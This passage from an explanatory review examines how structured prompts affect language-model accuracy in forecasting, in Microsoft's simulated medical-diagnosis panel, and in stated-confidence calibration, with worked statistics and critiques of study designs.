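The Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select prompts did by far the worst, and they come closest to the structured prompts that people recommend for hard problems. Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, the probability before considering the specifics, and revises it with each piece of evidence to reach a posterior. The propose-evaluate-select prompt has the model propose five answers, weigh their strengths and weaknesses, and choose the most promising.

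These small changes matter because the models did only slightly better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Averaged over all the prompts, the models scored between 0.208 and 0.227, so worsening by 0.03 would remove most or all of that lead.

### Why the abstract mentions base rates

With 37 prompts, some will beat the control by luck. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when the prompt has no effect, is below 0.05. If none of the 37 prompts had any effect, about two would still reach significance (37 × 0.05 = 1.85). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85%.

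Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/37, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The frequency prompt had a p-value of about 0.010, which would have been significant on its own. It was the third smallest, though, so its threshold was 0.05 × 3/37, or about 0.004, and it failed. Only the Bayesian and propose-evaluate-select prompts passed. (The published table seems to apply the correction twice, so its p-value for the frequency prompt is 0.774 when one correction gives 0.128. The conclusion is the same.)

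The abstract still reports slight benefits from references to base rates. These come from a second, simpler preregistered analysis, in which the frequency prompt improved the score by 0.019 and the base-rate prompt by 0.016. Both effects were significant after correction, as was the effect of a prompt that first asked for a general principle. This analysis treats the roughly 390 forecasts per prompt as independent, but they come from four models answering the same 100 questions, and models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where the four models' results were perfectly correlated, the effective sample would be 100, and the frequency prompt's t-statistic would fall from 3.3 to about 1.7, which is not significant.

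All the prompts also shared a single control, which each model ran once per question. If the control happened to do badly on these questions, every other prompt would look a little better than it is. Two results suggest this may have happened. In the simpler analysis, 25 of the 37 prompts beat the control, and nine did so significantly before correction, including one that only told the model to repeat the question. The benefit of base rates may be real, since it agrees with research on human forecasters, but this study does not prove it.

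### More confidence, but no more information

The Bayesian prompt may have made forecasts worse by making the models more confident without making them better informed. Its forecasts were further from 50% than any other prompt's, and the formula for the expected score implies that unfounded confidence worsens the score. The published averages allow a rough test of this explanation.

Let D be the average squared distance of the forecasts from 0.5. Let G be their average movement from 0.5 towards the right answer, so that movement towards the wrong answer counts as negative. Then

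Brier score = 0.25 + D − G

For instance, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.25 + 0.09 − 0.30 = 0.04. A prompt that only makes forecasts more confident raises D and leaves G unchanged, so the Brier score should rise by the same amount as D. The paper gives the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts under each prompt, which are enough to calculate D.

| Prompt | Change in D | Change in Brier score | Implied change in G |
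|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.027 | +0.030 | −0.003 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.015 | +0.033 | −0.018 |
| Chain of thought | +0.017 | −0.011 | +0.028 |

The explanation fits the Bayesian prompt well, since its forecasts moved further from 50% without getting closer to the truth on balance. The explanation accounts for only about half of the damage from propose-evaluate-select, which also moved forecasts towards the wrong answer. Chain of thought moved forecasts almost as far from 50% as propose-evaluate-select did, but in the right direction more often, so more extreme forecasts aren't a problem in themselves. The calculation is approximate because some forecasts are missing, but the simpler analysis leads to the same conclusions.

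Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the probabilistic reasoning behind it. They could do this by double counting. Suppose a model starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and generates a consideration that doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. If it states the same consideration in three different ways and updates each time, the odds become 24 to 7, or 77%. The models in this study couldn't look anything up, so their "new" information had to come from the same memory as the prior. Nobody has checked their written reasoning for this error. The error would matter elsewhere too, since a system for medical diagnosis also prompts a model to update in a Bayesian manner.

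### Longer prompts and reasoning models

A single added instruction may be too weak to help, so the team ran a second study on 18 longer prompts. Some combined the better instructions from the first study. Others came from earlier forecasting papers or from OpenAI and Anthropic tools that write prompts. The team kept the four older models and 100 questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

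No prompt was significantly better than the control. The best result, an improvement of 0.009, came from a prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, imagined scenarios and the frequency question. Base rates and chain of thought had each improved the score by 0.011 on their own, but together they had no effect. The team had picked the ingredients by their results on the same 100 questions used to test the combinations, which should have inflated the combinations' scores. The combinations still showed no clear gain, which suggests that some of the earlier improvements were luck.

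One prompt made forecasts significantly worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023. Experienced human forecasters had written it for an earlier paper. It has the model state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, estimate new odds assuming each is true, and combine everything into a final answer. The researchers say the reasoning models responded much like the others, but their tables pool all six models, so a difference between the two kinds would be hard to see.

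The models were from 2024. The first study limited each answer to 2,000 tokens, and the second doubled that limit for the reasoning models. Truncation can't explain much of the harm in the first study, since 388 of 400 Bayesian forecasts and 391 of 400 propose-evaluate-select forecasts were complete. A more serious limitation is that the models had no news to work from. A method for weighing evidence may do little for a forecaster who has none, and current systems search for news before they answer.

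### Prompts with the news supplied

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested prompts on models that were given recent news coverage of each question, gathered by a service called AskNews. His prompt optimizer tried 100 prompts on 112 questions, altering and combining the best ones as it went, and he then ran the top few on 230 held-out questions. His control was already a structured prompt that had the model write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, and one scenario each for No and Yes.

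Without waiting for the outcomes, Wilson calculated the score each forecast would earn on average if the combined forecast of Metaculus users were the true probability. Higher scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0, and copying the combined forecast would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Control prompt | Two best optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 and 19.7 |
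| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 and 18.1 |

Only GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, clearly improved, and it had been doing worse than if it had always forecast 50%. GPT-4.1 improved moderately, but its 90% intervals overlap. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly worse with both new prompts. The prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 also helped OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini but lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A tuned prompt may therefore suit one company's models better than another's.

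The gain for GPT-4.1 did not appear when forecasts were scored against real outcomes. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, in a live tournament in autumn 2025, the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while its baseline averaged 4.71. Scores in these tournaments compare a bot with the other entrants, and 0 is average. A bot's average is typically uncertain by three or four points either way, so the result doesn't show that the optimized prompt made forecasts worse. Wilson's optimizer rewarded agreement with the crowd's forecasts rather than accuracy. Metaculus lists several untested explanations for the missing gain, including that the crowd's forecasts were out of date.

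In the spring 2026 tournament, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh of the 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, ahead of bots using newer models such as GPT-5.2 at its standard setting. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists no GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt among the top twelve, and without that bot's score we can't tell from the ranking how much the optimized prompt contributed.

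Wilson also noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names seemed to do worse than the control, and again in a second round of experiments. The samples were small and he only skimmed the results. Still, these models had fresh news to update on, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to be the whole reason such prompts fail.

### Where later systems get their accuracy

In early 2025 the model mattered most. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that a house bot with one prompt and OpenAI's o1 won the tournament, while most competitors used cheaper models. By spring 2026 the best house bot, which used GPT-5.1, placed only 18th of 173, behind bots with better harnesses. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that forecasting harnesses usually guide the model through a long research process and include advice on when to hand parts of the work to other copies.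 In autumn 2025 the five best bots with harnesses beat the baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates this with nine months of progress in the underlying models, though some of the lead is luck because the five were selected for their high scores.

The total gain from a harness doesn't show how much each prompt in it contributes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for ablations, experiments that remove or change one component and keep the rest the same.

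Search has one of the largest measured effects. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search for news and forecast separately, and a supervisor agent reconciles their answers. According to Metaculus, removing search made the system's Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. The full system scored 0.100 on 64 live questions. If both figures come from the same test, the version without search scored about 0.36, which is much worse than always answering 50%. The choice of search service seems to matter far less. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots on DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements, and their scores were close.

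In the cleanest recent comparison, Metaculus entered eight models twice in the same tournament with the same prompt, once at standard reasoning effort and once at higher effort. All eight scored better at higher effort, and GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If effort made no difference, the higher setting would win all eight comparisons by chance only once in 256 trials. That figure assumes the comparisons were independent, but they all used the same questions. More reasoning with an unchanged prompt improved scores more consistently than any rewording in Wilson's tests.

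Repeating a forecast and averaging the results helps for a mathematical reason. For any set of forecasts f₁, …, fₙ of the same event,

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three runs give 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. Averaging the forecasts first gives 60%, which gets a better score of 0.16. The propose-evaluate-select prompt loses this benefit because it produces five answers and keeps only one. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes how xAI's Grok system, one of the top entries on ForecastBench, makes eight separate forecasts, with optional searches, and reports their mean.

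Adding weak forecasters can make an averaged forecast less accurate, because they can raise the average Brier score by more than the variance among forecasts lowers it. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of bots with professional human forecasters. The ten best bots together scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

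Two other methods can improve forecasts without changing the prompt. A statistical correction fitted to past forecasts improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, slightly more than the best prompt did in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues. Developers can also train a model on questions whose outcomes are already known. The British startup Mantic did this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and raised the model's score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

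The evidence on individual steps inside the best systems is much weaker. In a survey of bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament, prize winners who calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (r = 0.38, p = 0.032), but this p-value is not corrected for the many features covered by the survey. After the spring 2026 tournament, the strongest marker of a bot's performance that Metaculus found was the use of GPT-5.4, which was not statistically significant. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* advises developers to work on research features more than on reasoning features, but warns that some of its correlations may be noise. Even a significant correlation could arise because better developers also calculate base rates. A proper test would run a leading system with and without the instruction to calculate base rates, on the same questions and with the same search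 results.

### How the best systems compare with people

In November 2025, Alur and colleagues claimed that their system equalled superforecasters. They tested it on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, where it scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. Metaculus distrusts such tests because a search can turn up articles from after the event. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this problem but estimate that it affected only 1.65% of search results.

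Results from live tournaments have since moved in the same direction. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. For example, the score is about −20 if the bots gave the outcome 49% and the professionals gave it 60%. The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two differences are well within chance, so the tournaments no longer show which team is better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

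The gap has nearly closed in other comparisons too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on that benchmark. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means a difference too small to detect statistically. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The seasonal competition is open to people and bots, and other AIs came second and fifth.

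## A simulated panel of doctors for diagnosis

A doctor with a puzzling patient, unlike the models in the main forecasting study, can ask another question or order another test, and the answer may change the diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI (2025) built a test of this process and a structured system to carry it out. Some of them had earlier worked on Medprompt, a method for answering medical exam questions. The diagnostic system lists hypotheses, assigns them probabilities and looks for evidence against them. Its reported gains are much larger than those in forecasting.

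### The test

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) consists of 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects cases that are difficult and instructive. Nori and colleagues hid the 56 most recent cases from their development team until the methods were final. Most of the 56 appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so they also serve as a check against memorisation.

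Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnostician, who may be a person or a model, can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers the requests. It reveals only what a doctor would learn from that question or test, and it refuses vague requests such as "blood work".

If the file doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper generates a fictional one that fits the case. In early trials it answered "Not Available", so diagnosticians could tell that they were no longer following the original doctors' approach. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, some real and some fictional. They flagged eight as possibly problematic and judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

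A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point rubric. An answer gets 5 if it is identical or more specific, and 4 if it names the right disease but misses a minor detail. It gets 3 if it is in the right general category but has a major error, such as the wrong cause. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The judge is o3, which also produced many of the diagnoses, so it might have favoured its own answers. However, physicians who graded 112 diagnoses disagreed with the judge on only five. They thought the judge was too strict on four of these.

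SDBench also keeps a running total of costs. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list, and each visit to the doctor costs $300. All the questions before the next test order count as one visit, so fifteen questions cost the same as one.

### Five roles for one model

The structured system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), imitates a panel of five doctors. A single language model plays all five roles.

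Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, ranked by probability, and updates it "in a Bayesian manner" after each finding. A similar instruction made forecasts worse, but the panel gets new evidence in every round.

Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading hypotheses. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and a test is positive in 90% of patients with the first and 10% of patients with the second. A positive result raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 90%. If the test were positive in 90% of patients with either disease, a positive result would leave the probability at 50%.

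Dr. Challenger looks for signs that the panel is clinging to its first impression, points out findings that contradict the leading diagnosis, and proposes tests that could refute it. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

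After this discussion, the panel asks up to five questions, orders up to three tests, or gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough. The software then prompts the panel with "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" and an invitation to order more tests. MAI-DxO is therefore partly a structured prompt and partly a harness.

The standard version has no spending limit. Another version adds a budget tracker, a separate model call that estimates how much the panel has spent and what the proposed tests would cost. The panel can then cancel some of the tests. The most accurate version is an ensemble, in which several panels work on the case independently and a final panel chooses the best diagnosis.

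### One patient

On 26 June 2025 the journal published the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and Nori and colleagues ran the panel on it the same day. The opening description also included thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen.

The panel began with five questions about the patient's symptoms, medicines and medical history. She was very thirsty, passed a lot of urine and had recently started taking desmopressin, a hormone drug. Five more questions, about autoimmune disease, exposures and family history, added little. In the third round the panel asked why she took desmopressin and what any scans had shown. Her doctors had diagnosed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that causes thirst and heavy urination. The scans showed abnormal tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

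The panel now ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that scars organs, as the most likely diagnosis. Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. Dr. Challenger noted that bone damage would favour Erdheim–Chester, but agreed to start with a cheap blood test for IgG4. The result was normal, at 62 mg per decilitre (the reference range is 4 to 86), and the panel moved IgG4-related disease to third place.

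In the fifth round, the panel ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. Dr. Challenger said in advance that signs of lymphoma in the biopsy would overturn the new leading diagnosis, Erdheim–Chester disease. All three results supported it. The panel gave that diagnosis, which was correct, and repeated it when the software prompted it to confirm.

The transcript ranks the diagnoses but gives no probabilities, so a reader can't check whether the model updated them correctly. It does show which findings the gatekeeper invented, including the list of medicines, the diabetes insipidus diagnosis, the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays. Diabetes insipidus is a known feature of Erdheim–Chester disease, and the gatekeeper could see the correct answer when it added this finding. The addition was reasonable because the original file mentioned thirst and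 heavy urination. Every diagnostician gets the same gatekeeper, which keeps comparisons fair, but real test results are often less helpful than these.

### Accuracy and cost

| Diagnostician | Cases | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 held-out | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | all 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, minimal prompt | all 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3, panel with budget tracker | all 304 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
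| o3, standard panel | all 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3, ensemble of panels | all 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The study's best-known claim, that the system is four times as accurate as doctors, is based on the system's score of 79.9% on all 304 cases and the doctors' 19.9% on 56 of them. Using different sets of cases doesn't exaggerate the system's advantage, because the models tended to do better on the 56 held-out cases. The panel with o3 got 47 of those 56 right (83.9%).

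The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. The gain was statistically significant for every model except OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. For those two, the panel significantly reduced costs instead. Weaker models gained most. With the minimal prompt, they considered fewer diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one.

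### What each part contributed

The scores for o3 on the 304 cases allow a rough division of the credit.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt to standard panel | +3.3 points (10 cases) | −$3,115 |
| Adding the budget tracker | −2.0 points (6 cases) | −$2,338 |
| Running an ensemble instead of one panel | +3.6 points (11 cases) | +$2,449 |

For o3, then, the roles mainly saved money. Accuracy was 3.3 points higher with the roles, but the 95% interval for that gain is about −3 to +10 points if we treat the two runs as independent samples. The ensemble's total gain of 6.9 points over the minimal prompt was significant, but about half of it came from running several panels.

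The first row measures all parts of the method together, including the limits on questions and tests and the request to reconsider. Nori and colleagues did not remove one role at a time, so nobody can tell from these results whether Dr. Challenger contributed anything. On the held-out cases, having the panel ask for one thing at a time gave the same accuracy as having it ask in batches and lowered the cost from $5,084 to $3,991.

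They also read cases on which plain o3 and the panel disagreed. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. On the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have taken a toxin in hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

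Nori and colleagues conclude that the panel often looked for disconfirming evidence where plain o3 stuck to its first impression. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it changed the result. The panel solved only 10 more cases than plain o3 overall, so if it solved more than 10 that plain o3 missed, it also missed some that plain o3 solved.

### A plain prompt that doesn't mention money

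The minimal prompt tells the model to order tests and ask questions, and explains the format. Its only advice on how much to investigate is "Make sure to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis." It doesn't mention cost, whereas the panel includes a doctor whose only job is to save money.

Much of the saving may therefore come from specifying the task. A fairer plain prompt would add a sentence or two, such as "Each test has a price, while a round of questions costs $300 in total. Keep the cost as low as you can without losing accuracy." If plain o3 then spent about $4,700 a case at the same accuracy, the debate between roles would have added little for this model.

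The minimal prompt shows what a user gets without special effort, and its uniform wording makes it easy to compare models from different companies. Nori and colleagues say they wanted to test "out-of-the-box" ability, which is a good reason to include such a baseline. But comparing against it can't show that the roles caused the improvement. Extra plain prompts would have been cheap to test, since the model itself costs only about $0.15 per case to run.

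### Equal inference budgets

The panel writes out a discussion before its requests, and the ensemble repeats the whole process several times. Both presumably use more computation than a single run of plain o3. Let B₀ be the computation that the plain run uses and B₁ the amount that the ensemble uses. The ensemble's gain has two parts:

S(ensemble, B₁) − S(plain, B₀) = [S(ensemble, B₁) − S(plain, B₁)] + [S(plain, B₁) − S(plain, B₀)]

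The total gain is 6.9 points. The missing number is S(plain, B₁), the score of the minimal prompt with the larger budget. An evaluator could measure it by running plain o3 repeatedly on each case until it had used as many tokens as the ensemble, then asking o3 to choose among its own diagnoses. If this scored 84%, then 5.4 of the 6.9 points would come from the extra computation and 1.5 from the structure. If it scored 79%, nearly all the gain would come from the structure.

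Repetition could plausibly explain much of the gain. If two runs of plain o3 made independent errors, at least one would be right in 1 − 0.214² = 95% of cases. The actual score would be lower, because real runs often make the same mistakes and the final choice between their answers can be wrong, but it would only need to reach 85.5% to match the ensemble.

SDBench needs a second control, because a diagnostician can spend money on tests as well as use tokens. Running plain o3 several times would let it order more tests than a single run and give it more information about the patient. The evaluator should therefore also fix each system's budget for tests. It would also be useful to give plain o3 all the findings that the panel had collected and ask for a diagnosis. If it did as well as the panel, the panel's advantage would be in choosing what to ask. If it did worse, the panel would also be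 better at interpreting the answers.

Nori and colleagues reply that computation is so much cheaper than medical tests that its cost hardly matters. A hospital choosing a system could reasonably agree. But the reply doesn't help someone decide whether to write a panel of roles into a prompt or just run the model more often.

The same problem affects other medical systems in which several model roles work together. *AI Consilium* (2026) argues that controls with equal computation are essential because such systems usually change several things at once. It cites a study in which these systems were only moderately more accurate than single models but used more than ten times as many tokens. It also warns that telling a model to act as a specialist doesn't reliably give it a specialist's knowledge.

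*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It counted the tokens that several methods used to predict diagnoses with Llama-3.1-70B, and found that how a method used its tokens mattered more than how many it used. The paper explains that doctors with different roles contribute different ideas, while repeated answers to one prompt are largely redundant. That is a sensible reason to expect roles to beat plain repetition, but the study used a different task and an older model, and it was also promoting its own panel method.

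### The doctors' 20%

The 21 physicians in the study practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. In practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They worked alone through a text chat and could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they averaged 11.8 minutes on each. The best of them got 41% right.

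Banning searches was reasonable because the cases and their answers are online. But the 20% figure is for generalists working from memory on cases chosen to be hard, so it isn't an estimate of how often doctors misdiagnose their patients.

On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the study with a fairer comparison. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that physicians who could consult reference materials scored 36.1%, against 83.2% for the panel. Without those materials, physicians scored about 22%, according to SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*. Human test scores evidently depend on elicitation too, here by about 14 points. The comparison still leaves out specialists and teams.

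The panel in that comparison ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 78.9% with the short prompt. So of the panel's 47-point lead over the doctors, about 43 points came from the model and 4 from using the panel.

### Newer models and emergency patients

The *Science* version also tested later models and a second set of patients. Inc. Russia gives these scores for the journal's difficult cases:

| Model, NEJM cases | Short prompt | Panel | Gain |
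|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 22 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% | about 15 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, gained the most. Even with the panel, it still scored about 10 points below GPT-5 with the short prompt, so choosing a stronger model helped more than adding structure.

The result for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. The model is newer than GPT-5 and gained almost four times as much from the panel. It appears to be 7 points worse than GPT-5 with the short prompt and about 4 points better with the panel, so the choice of prompt reverses their order. Either difference could be due to chance. The difference between the two models' gains is about 11 points and is more reliable, with an interval of roughly 2 to 20 if the four scores are independent and all 304 cases were used.

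This counts against a simple rule that structure helps less as models improve. GPT-5.5 spent slightly less with the panel, so its gain did not come from buying more tests. It may have chosen better tests or used more computation to interpret them, but the published comparison can't separate these explanations.

The second set of patients came from emergency departments. On these cases the panel scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%, but the panel had no clear advantage over the short prompt. The panel did not notably improve GPT-5's accuracy or cost, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with either method at a similar cost.

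One possible reason is that ordinary cases don't need a panel. The test may also leave little room for improvement. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 records in the full set and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. Microsoft used 325 records for the evaluation and kept the rest for development. If the unreviewed labels are wrong equally often, a perfect diagnostician would agree with only about 82% to 86% of the reference diagnoses. GPT-5.5 has reached that range with the short prompt. A better test of the panel would use emergency cases and have clinicians check every label.

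All these results come from text simulations. Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent doctors. Microsoft has released SDBench for some of the journal's cases, so outsiders can check part of the existing work. The *Science* study did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

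### Other structured diagnostic systems

There is still little independent replication. *GraphDx* (2026) runs MAI-DxO on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3, with the same simulated patients, test results and judge for every method, which is a good way to isolate the design of the diagnostician. But the researchers are comparing MAI-DxO with their own system, and people usually put more effort into tuning their own.

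Similar systems have had mixed results. *TeamMedAgents* (2025) reports that using a team of roles typically adds 10 to 20 points on Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and less on frontier models. This agrees with most of Microsoft's results, but not the one for GPT-5.5.

*EviDx* (2026) makes the model write down a probability for each candidate diagnosis and warns it if it tries to finish while the probabilities are still too flat. It measures flatness by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th diagnosis. Three equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1.58 bits, while probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.57 bits. On one dataset, the system improved multiple-choice accuracy for both GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but its effect on open-ended diagnosis depended more on the model. A rule like this relies on the model giving sound probabilities, since an overconfident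 model will pass the check too early.

The steps can also be a starting point for training. *CDPR* (2026) prompts a model to keep a short list of diagnoses, choose the examination that best separates them, and stop when it has enough evidence, then trains the model by rewarding it for reaching the correct diagnosis. A model trained this way might later need less instruction.

The most direct evidence on whether a challenger helps is a null result. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* added a critic to a single-agent system to challenge its list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the single agent left little room for improvement. The critic also worked without MAI-DxO's other roles, so a challenger might still be useful in a full panel.

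## Asking for several answers with probabilities

Microsoft's diagnostic panel ranked three diseases by probability, Piper's photo prompt required a table of five candidate places, and one of the worst forecasting prompts required five candidate answers. Each of these combined a list of candidates with other steps, so the scores don't show what the list contributed. Researchers have also studied such lists more or less on their own, by asking a model for several answers with a probability for each.

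### Three different probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model's internal probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for each token. The model might give 40% to "Canberra", 30% to "It's Canberra", 20% to "The capital is Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney". The first three replies mean the same thing and total 90%, but no single reply gets more than 40%.

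The frequency of an answer is how often it comes up when the user repeats the question. In 100 runs, about 90 replies would name Canberra in one wording or another.

The model can also write that it is 95% sure. It generates this stated probability as text, so the figure need not match the 90%. None of these numbers is necessarily the chance that the answer is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word fits the ones around it.

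A model's internal activity may predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind the stated confidence. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

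### Calibration

A model is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it states 80%, and likewise at every other level. Suppose it answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% and gets 48 right, which is 80%. On the other 40 it states 60% and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 10 points and 0 points, and their average, weighted by the number of questions, is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points

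This is the expected calibration error. A model that stated 72% every time would have an error of zero, since it got 72 of the 100 right, but its confidence would not help a reader find the mistakes.

A second metric, AUROC, measures that. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model in the example scores 62%, and the one that always states 72% scores 50%, which is no better than chance. Both properties affect the Brier score.

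### One guess or several

In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared one guess with two or four guesses, each with a probability of being correct. They took the model's most probable guess as its answer. The idea came from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. The team tested five models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are GPT-4's calibration errors:

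| | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses | One guess, rescaled | Four guesses, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| SciQ | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 | 0.156 | 0.144 |

Asking for more guesses helped a lot on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but not on TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated. The last two columns show results after temperature scaling, which fits one number to the data and uses it to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. This correction removes most of the advantage of four guesses, so listing alternatives seems to have worked largely by making GPT-4 state lower probabilities, rather than by helping it tell good answers from bad ones. That is still useful to someone who has no questions with known answers on which to fit a correction.

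Tian and colleagues also measured confidence by how often the most common answer appeared over ten runs. For GPT-4, this measure was worse calibrated than the stated probability on all three datasets (0.219 against 0.201 on SciQ, for example).

### Overconfidence in older and newer models

Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, as people often do when they talk. GPT-4 did best, with an average calibration error of 18 points, but its AUROC was only 62.7%. On the math set GSM8K with chain of thought, it got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 6.4 points, but its stated confidence couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

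With GPT-3.5, they compared a ranked list of guesses with repeated runs on five of the sets:

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, stated confidence | 25.0 points | 56.4% |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 17.8 points | 65.2% |
| Agreement among five chains of thought | 18.7 points | 73.0% |

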